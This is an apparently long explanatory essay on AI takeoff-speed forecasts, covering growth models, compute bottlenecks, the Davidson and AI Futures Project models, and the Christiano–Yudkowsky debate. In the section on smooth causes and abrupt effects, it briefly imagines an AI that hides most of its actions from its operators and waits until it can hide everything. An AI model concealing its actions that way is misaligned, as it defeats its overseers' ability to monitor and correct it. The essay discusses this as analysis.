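Here k is a constant that sets the initial pace and is unrelated to the reactor's k. The exponent r determines how today's quality affects the speed of further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A rises, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1. The table uses a starting A of 1 and a k of 0.5 per year.

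| Years | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |

The first column grows linearly and the third exponentially. The last reaches infinity at exactly four years. Solomonoff's model has r = 2, because each doubling of speed also doubles the growth rate. After one year the values are still close together, so early data would be poor evidence about which curve AI is following.

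To find r, researchers usually start from an economic model of how ideas accumulate:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is normally at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A then has an exponent below 1, so growth fades if L is constant, and steady progress requires more and more researchers.

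Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

so r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. For example, take λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 1.74, while the growing difficulty of ideas divides it by 1.52. The growth rate rises by 15%. If β were 1 instead, it would fall by 13%.

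Many authors report the ratio λ/β, which passes 1 at the same point. Confusingly, Chan and colleagues also call this ratio r. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but for two of them the 90% range extends below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists these alongside a separate estimate of 0.83 for chess programs.

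Chan and colleagues use the averages λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 to calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. Each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today, and software about 500 times as efficient. Over the same period, the price-performance of leading chips would rise by less than 60% on its usual trend.

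The 17-month figure depends on a λ of 1.40, which is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. With λ capped at 1 and its ratio to β unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so the software gains they measure may include some that only larger models made possible. On the other hand, they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

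A value of r slightly below 1 wouldn't guarantee a slow takeoff either. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Suppose that automation multiplies research labor by 1,000 and that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, so r = 0.9. The pace of progress jumps about 32-fold, then falls by 7% with each doubling of A. After ten doublings, it is still 16 times the old pace. If doublings took 4.5 months before automation, these ten would take about two months in total. The weakest point of this calculation is its assumption that only labor limits research.

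### When compute is scarce

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the supply of chips stays fixed, they may have to wait for compute to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily extra research labor can replace extra compute. When the price of labor rises by 1% relative to that of compute, companies increase their compute per worker by σ%.

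The last column of this table shows how research effort changes if labor grows a millionfold while compute stays fixed, assuming the two inputs have equal weight.

| Substitution | Condition for explosive growth | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (σ below 1, here 0.5) | β below 0 | 2-fold |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | λ × labor's weight above β | 1,000-fold |
| Easy (σ above 1, here 2) | λ above β | 250,000-fold |

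In the first row, a million times as many researchers get only twice as much done, because compute has become the limit. Explosive growth would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, well inside the easy case. But an experiment may need to be nearly as large as the latest models to be informative, and those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead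 of raw compute, their estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking can't replace experiments at all.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. They rest on 27 observations, one per company per year. There was no good data on research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The two results still identify the main dispute, which is whether small experiments can predict what will work in the largest models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, though such tests may reveal little about frontier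 systems. Better extrapolation would relieve the compute shortage, but more efficient algorithms wouldn't, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training in the same proportion.

Tadepalli instead studies the compute used to run the AI researchers themselves, and leaves out experiments. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves in both *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, and *efficiency*, how much it gets done per unit of compute on those tasks.

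Without gains in capability, the tasks that only people can do limit total research. With Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, even unlimited compute could not raise research output above about 6 times what people produce alone if AI did half the tasks, or about 370 times if it did 90% of them. Capability gains without efficiency gains spread the same compute over more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

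Tadepalli estimates a ratio like λ/β for both capability and efficiency, and each has to be above 1. The capability ratio is 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency ratio is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, though Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion.

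Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and the rate of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Of Tadepalli's four sources for that rate, one implies that efficiency grows 9% a year and another that it more than triples each year. What happens to the software loop may depend on this rate, which can't be inferred from hardware statistics.

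### How short can a generation get?

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately sped up the search for the next. But somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute anything. Ord shows that if every generation takes at least some minimum time, A can't reach infinity by any given date. Only a finite number of generations fit in before then, and each adds a finite amount, however large.

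But finite growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose each generation takes three months, roughly the length of a long training run today, and adds A² to A:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$$

A starts at 1 and grows in three-month steps to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after a year. Three months later it is about 3.3 million. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after three months. A minimum generation time prevents that, but it still allows a takeoff that almost everyone would call fast.

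Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink toward zero, because the important feedback loops involve slow steps. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, could take decades. Improving the way a model is initially trained takes months. An AI can redesign its *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to tools and instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. The slowest loops are in hardware, so the hardware trend could look ordinary for most of a period of fast software improvement.

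He thinks progress could plausibly rise in several phases. It would start as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI took over, generations would get shorter and the growth rate would climb until the generation time reached its minimum. Growth would then continue as a much steeper exponential before leveling off near some limit. For example, if every generation doubles A and the generation time falls from a year to a month, A goes from doubling each year to growing about 4,000-fold each year. Chan and colleagues say the cycle could be shortened by continuing to improve an existing model after its initial training or by making training itself more efficient, but that it is unclear how far either can go.

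### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic and OpenAI, report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the company makes progress. If writing code was never the slowest part of a project, using AI to write it may not finish the project much sooner.

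Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. AI is also worse than people at some research tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6, for instance, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its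 own.

Four releases in five weeks is fast, but the models differ in their trade-offs between speed and depth, so they don't represent four generations of progress. If staying on the trend takes more work every year, AI could do a large and growing share of that work without lifting progress above the trend. The commenter made this point about computers and chip design. Comparing the lab's progress with its own earlier trend would give better evidence of a speed-up.

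AI might also ease the shortage of compute for experiments by choosing better experiments to run. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were sometimes more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

If a company could learn as much from half the experiments by choosing them better, the effect would be like having twice as many chips to run experiments on. A chip buyer with a fixed budget would have to wait about two years for price-performance to improve enough to give the same increase. But an AI that is good at picking promising ideas might still need very large training runs to find out which ones work at the frontier.

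## Models in which steady inputs give a fast takeoff

A takeoff can be fast even if AI does none of the research. Suppose that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has measured since 2020, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given result threefold a year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Suppose also that AI able to do all of people's cognitive work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of it. Closing that gap takes

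$$T = \frac{\ln 10{,}000}{\ln (5 \times 3)} \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

The combined rate is close to the one in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, where effective training compute doubles about every three months, or grows about 16-fold a year. The next table varies the two growth rates while keeping the gap at 10,000.

| Growth in compute per year | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 3-fold | 4-fold |
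|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (frontier training) | 4.9 years | 3.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 2.5-fold (AI chips sold) | 7.8 years | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 1.37-fold (cheaper chips, level spending) | 16 years | 6.5 years | 5.4 years |

The width of the gap matters at least as much. At 15-fold growth a year, a tenfold gap closes in about 10 months and a billionfold gap in about 7.7 years.

### How fast algorithms improve

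The threefold rate is much less certain than the fivefold one. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a language model at a given score on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download, whose sellers have to compete on price, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. This gave a rate of about threefold a year.

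According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, these three figures agree largely by coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, not of training them. Running costs fall partly because developers train small models to imitate large ones, which doesn't make the next large model cheaper to train.

Epoch AI's estimate has a different problem, which is that it can count gains from scale as improvements in algorithms. Around 2018, developers of language models switched to a design called the transformer, whose advantage over the older design grows with scale. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as its predecessor at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. Epoch AI's method would then record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

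Apart from the transformer itself, the essay puts all gains in core learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Better training data and better use of chips come on top of that. For example, a small model called nanochat costs $73 to train and matches OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. The essay suggests a way to split this 600-fold saving:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
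- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from better use of the chips
- 8-fold from better data

The split is a guess by someone with no experience training language models. Its non-hardware part amounts to a 100-fold gain in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, with compute still growing fivefold a year, the 10,000-fold gap takes 4.1 years to close instead of 3.4.

The crossing time depends little on whether the gains come from algorithms or data, as long as they continue. It depends more on whether the gains require scale. If part of the measured progress in algorithms comes from making models larger, that part will slow when compute growth slows. The lower rows of the table assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate while compute grows more slowly, so the crossing times in those rows may be too short.

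### Davidson's model

The 10,000-fold gap comes from Tom Davidson, who built a model of takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to the point when it could readily do all of them. AI could "readily" do a task if using it would be profitable and would take less than a year to set up.

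An earlier Open Philanthropy forecast had assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve at steady exponential rates. In Davidson's model, their pace depends on how much research people and AI do:

1. Companies spend money on training runs, hardware research and software research. Spending rises faster once investors realize how valuable AI could be.
2. The research improves chips and algorithms, with diminishing returns.
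3. Cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets together raise the effective compute of the largest training run.
4. The more effective compute a system has, the larger the share of tasks it can do, including tasks in hardware and software research.
5. AI takes over those research tasks, which speeds up step 2.

Each step is gradual. Davidson expected automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research to speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% to speed it up about 1.8 times.

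He gave these probabilities in 2023, all of them conditional on AI that can do every cognitive task arriving by 2100:

| | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| The same, if full automation needs 100,000 times less compute than he thought | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| From 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |

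The last row is slower because of where the count begins. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time AI could do 20% of all tasks, it would already be able to do a much larger share of research tasks.

These are forecasts of what AI could do. If people keep control of AI, Davidson expected its use to spread more slowly, taking about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of tasks.

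### What drives the result

Davidson thinks the width of the gap is probably the most important factor. Closing a 10,000-fold gap in three years, his median, requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year on average. At that pace, a tenfold gap would take nine months to close and a billionfold gap nearly seven years. These times are only illustrative, because in the full model changing the gap would also change the growth rate.

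Automating research has a smaller effect. In Davidson's simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, so a takeoff that lasts three years with automated research would last about seven and a half without it.

Yet the calculation at the start of this section gave 3.4 years with no automation, because compute and algorithms have recently grown faster than Davidson assumed, as the forecasting group AI Futures Project notes in *AI Futures Model* (2025). With newer data, Davidson's model puts full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s, instead of around 2040. If AI research also shortened the 3.4 years by a factor of 2.5, takeoff would last about 16 months. But spending can't keep growing at recent rates for long, so the slower rows of the table may become the better guide.

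The model also bears on the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky over whether a slower takeoff brings superintelligence sooner or later. If the difficulty of full automation stays the same, a wider gap means AI starts helping with research earlier. Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by about three years. This supports Christiano's view that a slower takeoff brings superintelligence sooner, if the difficulty is fixed.

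### How the forecasts have changed

Davidson and his colleague Houlden later studied whether AI can keep speeding up its own progress through software alone. Forethought reports their 2025 estimate that each doubling of research effort brings 1.2 doublings in the quality of AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50%, rising to 75% if AI also designs better chips and 90% if robots build the chip factories too. These odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

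The AI Futures Project's model breaks AI's takeover of research into three stages. In the first, AI automates all the coding at a leading company. In the second, it matches the best human researchers in *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks.

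In December 2025, with parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. The numbers look similar to Davidson's, but they cover a different range of capabilities, from the automation of one profession to well beyond human ability.

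An important quantity in this model is the ratio of each doubling time for research speed to the one before, if only research taste improves. The group's previous model, from April 2025, used a ratio of about 0.7, but in the new model's median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about 10 months at the old ratio and six and a half years at the new one.

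The old model held compute fixed, so it tended to give either a very fast takeoff or a very slow one. The split is less stark in the new model because compute keeps growing, which helps progress continue when the research loop is too weak to accelerate by itself. The steady hardware trend therefore makes the slowest takeoffs less likely.

The AI Futures Project revised its model again in 2026, adding the time it takes to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better software. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste by about 10%, because of a forthcoming evaluation. The forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible.

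### An 18-month takeoff with steady compute

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a much smaller model, in which it is easier to see where the speed comes from. Gan, an economist, wanted to know how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. Takeoff in the model begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. An index of ability, F, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second:

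$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \theta\, e^{\rho F} \sqrt{xK}$$

K is a company's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it uses for research, set at one half. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so steady growth in compute alone doubles the pace once a year. The factor $e^{\rho F}$ is research productivity, which rises as AI gets better at research. Gan sets ρ so that productivity grows tenfold over the takeoff. The constant θ sets the initial speed.

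Takeoff lasts 18 months. The index takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only about 3 to cover the second half. By the end, progress is 28 times as fast as at the start, with compute contributing a factor of 2.8 and research productivity a factor of 10.

To separate their effects, we can keep the same initial speed and switch each one off in turn.

| | First half | Second half | Whole takeoff |
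|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows, productivity rises | 15 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| Compute grows, productivity stays level | 21 months | 9 months | 30 months |
| Compute stays level, productivity rises | 24 months | 8 months | 32 months |
| Both stay level | 40 months | 40 months | 81 months |

Research feedback alone cuts the takeoff from nearly seven years to about two and a half, and so does steady growth in compute alone. Compute growth therefore contributes as much to the speed as the feedback does, even though compute stays on its exponential trend throughout. The final acceleration occurs only when both are present.

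Gan assumed the 18-month takeoff, taking the number from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and choosing θ to reproduce it. Gan also assumed the tenfold rise in productivity, and describes the calibration as illustrative. In the paper's version with a 36-month takeoff, the same equations give about 32 months for the first half and 4 for the second. The late acceleration therefore persists when the assumed total is doubled, but it still depends on the assumed rise in productivity.

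Gan defines the index so that research at the halfway point, F = ½, is about 3.2 times as productive as at the start. AI might be able to do 30% of a scientist's work at that point, or 95%. A different index would put the halfway point on a different date, but the whole takeoff would still take 18 months.

Because compute grows steadily, a pause can make the later takeoff faster. If a company stops its research for a year at the start of takeoff while its stock of chips keeps growing, it resumes with four times the compute and twice the initial speed. The takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18. Gan worries about a rival that secretly breaks an agreement to pause. At the start of a pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but after two years of pause it would need less than six.

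### A single scale for ability

Davidson's model and its successors use a single number, effective compute, to predict what an AI system can do. Real systems have uneven abilities. They have huge memories, never tire and can learn from more examples than any person could see, so they may do a fifth of all tasks long before they can do the rest. Davidson suggests that machines may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from able to automate everything.

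Davidson notes that much of his evidence for a narrow gap assumes that intelligence lies on a single line. For example, the comparison between human and chimpanzee brains suggests a gap of about tenfold only on that assumption. He acknowledges that the assumption makes his model predict a faster takeoff.

The AI Futures Project has similar doubts. In its 2026 update, the group calls the idea that one number for training compute determines ability "increasingly fraught", and its own conversion from skill at AI research to general ability is very rough. If AI learns to do research well before it learns everything else, the research stages could be short while the transition across the whole economy takes a long time.

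### Guessed gaps and familiar answers

No one has measured the gap in compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do them all. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how Davidson arrived at a range from tenfold to a billionfold, with 10,000 near the middle. The largest models at the time had used about 10²⁴ operations, and his median estimate for full automation was 10³⁶, a trillion times as many. He divided that by 1,000 because AI then seemed far from doing 20% of jobs, which gives the upper end of a billion. The lower end is based on differences between people. A person of modest ability can do many jobs, and the difference in brain size between such a person and a brilliant one is worth less than a factor of ten in compute. This reasoning is sensible, but it could equally support a median of 1,000 or 100,000.

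Davidson's model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, most of them educated guesses. A post on Astral Codex Ten raises the concern that forecasters adjust such guesses until the answer seems sensible, which in practice means close to what people around them already believe. The post treats the takeoff forecast as less suspect than the arrival date, because there was less prevailing opinion about takeoff to match. The AI Futures Project also admits it may have favored parameters that confirmed its existing views, though its members tried not to look at the results while choosing them.

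Small models have the same weakness, but it is easier to see. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecasts the start of takeoff using only arithmetic on three inputs: AI now makes programmers twice as fast, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and full automation of coding corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speed-up is only 1.04-fold, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, it takes nearly four years. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that the gain has been doubling every two months, which would shorten the 21 months to less than nine.

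Changing a model's equations can affect its forecast more than changing its inputs. When the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model, its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Improvements to the model caused more of that change than new evidence about AI did. For instance, the old model left out diminishing returns to software research, and an error made it overestimate how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo has said he trusts the new model's takeoff forecasts less than its arrival dates.

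When Astral Codex Ten varied the settings in Davidson's model, most changes moved the dates without removing the acceleration. The acceleration disappeared if extra researchers added almost nothing, or if the tasks AI couldn't do held up everything else. It also disappeared with the model's "conservative" settings, even after the blog restored those two parameters to their usual values, so several cautious guesses can together remove the acceleration even if none of them does so alone.

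All these models are smooth by construction, so we can't use them to learn whether AI progress will be smooth. If someone discovers a new kind of AI that needs far less compute, the gap could close at once. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of progress somewhere around the human range, and he adjusted his forecast outside the model to account for such possibilities. Models can also leave out slow steps in research that nobody has thought of. Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, allows for these by setting a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

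A simpler model can help test whether a result depends on the details of a larger one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the simpler model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. The model reaches these results without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste, which drive the fastest forecasts in the larger model. But both models extrapolate current trends in compute and algorithms, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

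## What a smooth hardware trend does rule out

Steady growth in training compute cannot by itself produce a takeoff that lasts days. Epoch AI estimates that training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so it grows by about 3% a week. If nothing else changed and AI crossed the human range in a week, that 3% would have to account for the whole difference between the weakest people and the best. In chess, 3% more computing power was associated with a gain of about three rating points, while the human range is more than 2,000 points wide. A takeoff that fast would need another cause, such as a much better algorithm, a sudden rise in spending or AI that quickly improves itself.

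This limit holds only if the compute ratio R isn't close to 1, which a graph of hardware progress can't show.

Falling hardware prices also don't give any single project much of a jump. If computing per dollar grows 37% a year, a company that buys its chips six months after a rival gets only about 17% more computing for its money. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* considers the case in which hardware is the last thing missing for human-level AI. A jump would then require a break in the earlier trend between compute and ability, with a system slightly short of compute far less able than one with enough.

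If software is the last thing missing, a smooth hardware trend does less to rule out a fast takeoff, because the chips would already exist and the first good program could run on them in many copies or at high speed. AI Impacts doubts that copying causes jumps by itself. A new audio player can spread to any number of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying would therefore matter most if the new AI were far better than anything already running on the chips.

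### Weaker systems first

Christiano argues that somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, because it is easier to build. That version would still be extremely useful, and people would pay for it. He also argues that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much to train a less powerful AI that could still transform it.

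In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied this to self-improvement. He said that if a system can improve itself explosively in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and the explosion would have started with the earlier system. If he is right, the first transformative AI won't arrive in a world where AI has had little effect.

But the weaker version could come five years or five days earlier. Christiano used a separate argument to estimate the duration. He expected AI's contribution to overtake people's at about the point where AI was improving as fast as people were, and would take roughly a year to become twice as useful. If AI were doubling in ability every ten seconds, it would have overtaken people long before.

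That one-year doubling time comes from the rate of progress at the time, and it applies only to the start. Christiano thought later doublings might take six months and then three. If the times kept halving, as in Solomonoff's model but with a shorter first step, they would add up to two years.

Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one in which no single project jumps ahead and creates an AI much more competent than any before it. This rules out a single laboratory starting from an ordinary position and overtaking the rest of the world. All the projects could still advance quickly together, as they did with computer-generated faces.

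People who reject a jump can disagree widely about speed. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* puts both Christiano and Hanson in this group, although Christiano expects growth that keeps accelerating and Hanson expects it to settle at a new, much faster rate.

### How rare large jumps are

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends in fields from bridge building to superconductors and found ten events that clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. The average rate of these jumps was 0.001 per trend per year, or about 1% per decade. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so they treat these figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

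In a second count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which lowers the rate to 8%.

These rates are hard to turn into odds for AI because the result depends on whether jumps are counted per data point or per year. About 1.4% of the new data points in AI Impacts' trends were large, clear jumps. If AI sets a new record every month, that rate gives a 40% chance of at least one jump in three years, but the yearly rate gives a 0.3% chance over the same period. The two ways of counting differ much less for the older technologies, which often went years between records.

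A jump in AI would also have to be very large to count. At the recent pace, even a jump of ten years' progress would be 140 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is more than four times the rise since the first reasoning models came out in 2024. AI could far surpass people without a jump that large.

### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

Yudkowsky accepts that something in the process will always be continuous, but he replied in the debate with Christiano that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." For example, an hour before the Chicago reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile of uranium that almost could. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators. It has good reason to wait to act until it can hide everything, so a small gain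 in skill could cause a large change in behavior.

Some of the jumps in the historical record happened this way. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes how airplanes gained speed and range in small steps from 1903. At first none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, so ships still held the record for the fastest crossing. When a plane had the range in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record jumped in a single day even though planes had improved gradually for years.

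Intercontinental ballistic missiles are an even clearer case. They have no power for most of their flight, so they can't cross an ocean unless they start out extremely fast. In 1957 the minimum time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have forecast this drop. It happened when a smooth trend crossed a threshold, and the hard part was knowing which trend to watch and where the threshold was.

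Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* similarly imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky later added that we could have predicted such changes from smooth trends if we had watched AI develop on a few other planets and knew where on the curve the changes happened.

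Christiano responded by asking for a better measure. If benchmark scores missed the point, he was willing to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or anything else Yudkowsky proposed. He also thought heavy investment would make sudden jumps less likely. In his view, AlphaGo beat the earlier trend by only a few years, because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. He expected a single project to find it much harder to leap ahead in an industry that had spent trillions of dollars.

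Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from the edge of a field, where there is little investment, and that somebody might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Events since then favor Christiano on the amount of spending. He described AI research budgets in the trillions and a huge expansion of chipmaking, a scenario Yudkowsky said his own model all but ruled out. Yearly spending on AI hardware is now close to $1 trillion. But investors can still miss the approach that matters, so this spending doesn't settle where a breakthrough would come from.

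Christiano stated two conditions on his case. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. He also said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if the field's total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

Even Christiano, the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff, was not very sure of it. At the time, he gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff by his own definition, and a 10–20% chance to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 69% chance to a slow takeoff by the same definition, close to Christiano's own figure.

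Christiano wanted a test that would break historical precedent. AI Impacts found possible precedents between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the spread of farming. But the world output figures for that period are mostly population estimates, and Christiano expects revisions to make those accelerations look gentler.

### What a lead is worth

If progress is smooth, several developers may stay close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In the newsletter's November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven months of progress.

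Suppose that two developers follow the same path six months apart. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the leader always has √5, or about 2.2, times as much as the follower. (At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval, fourfold and sixfold a year, the factor is 2.0 or 2.4.) If the lead is L months long, the share of the human range that it covers, counted in doublings, is

$$\frac{L/D}{\log_2 R} = \frac{L}{T}$$

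which is just the lead divided by the crossing time. The table below also shows the result at the slower pace of chip sales, from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and at the faster pace of effective compute, where R counts better algorithms too.

| Doubling time | Size of a six-month lead | Share of range if R = 4 | R = 100 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
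| 9 months (chips sold) | 1.6 times | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| 5.2 months (training compute) | 2.2 times | 58% | 17% | 9% |
| 2.9 months (effective compute) | 4.2 times | All of it | 31% | 16% |

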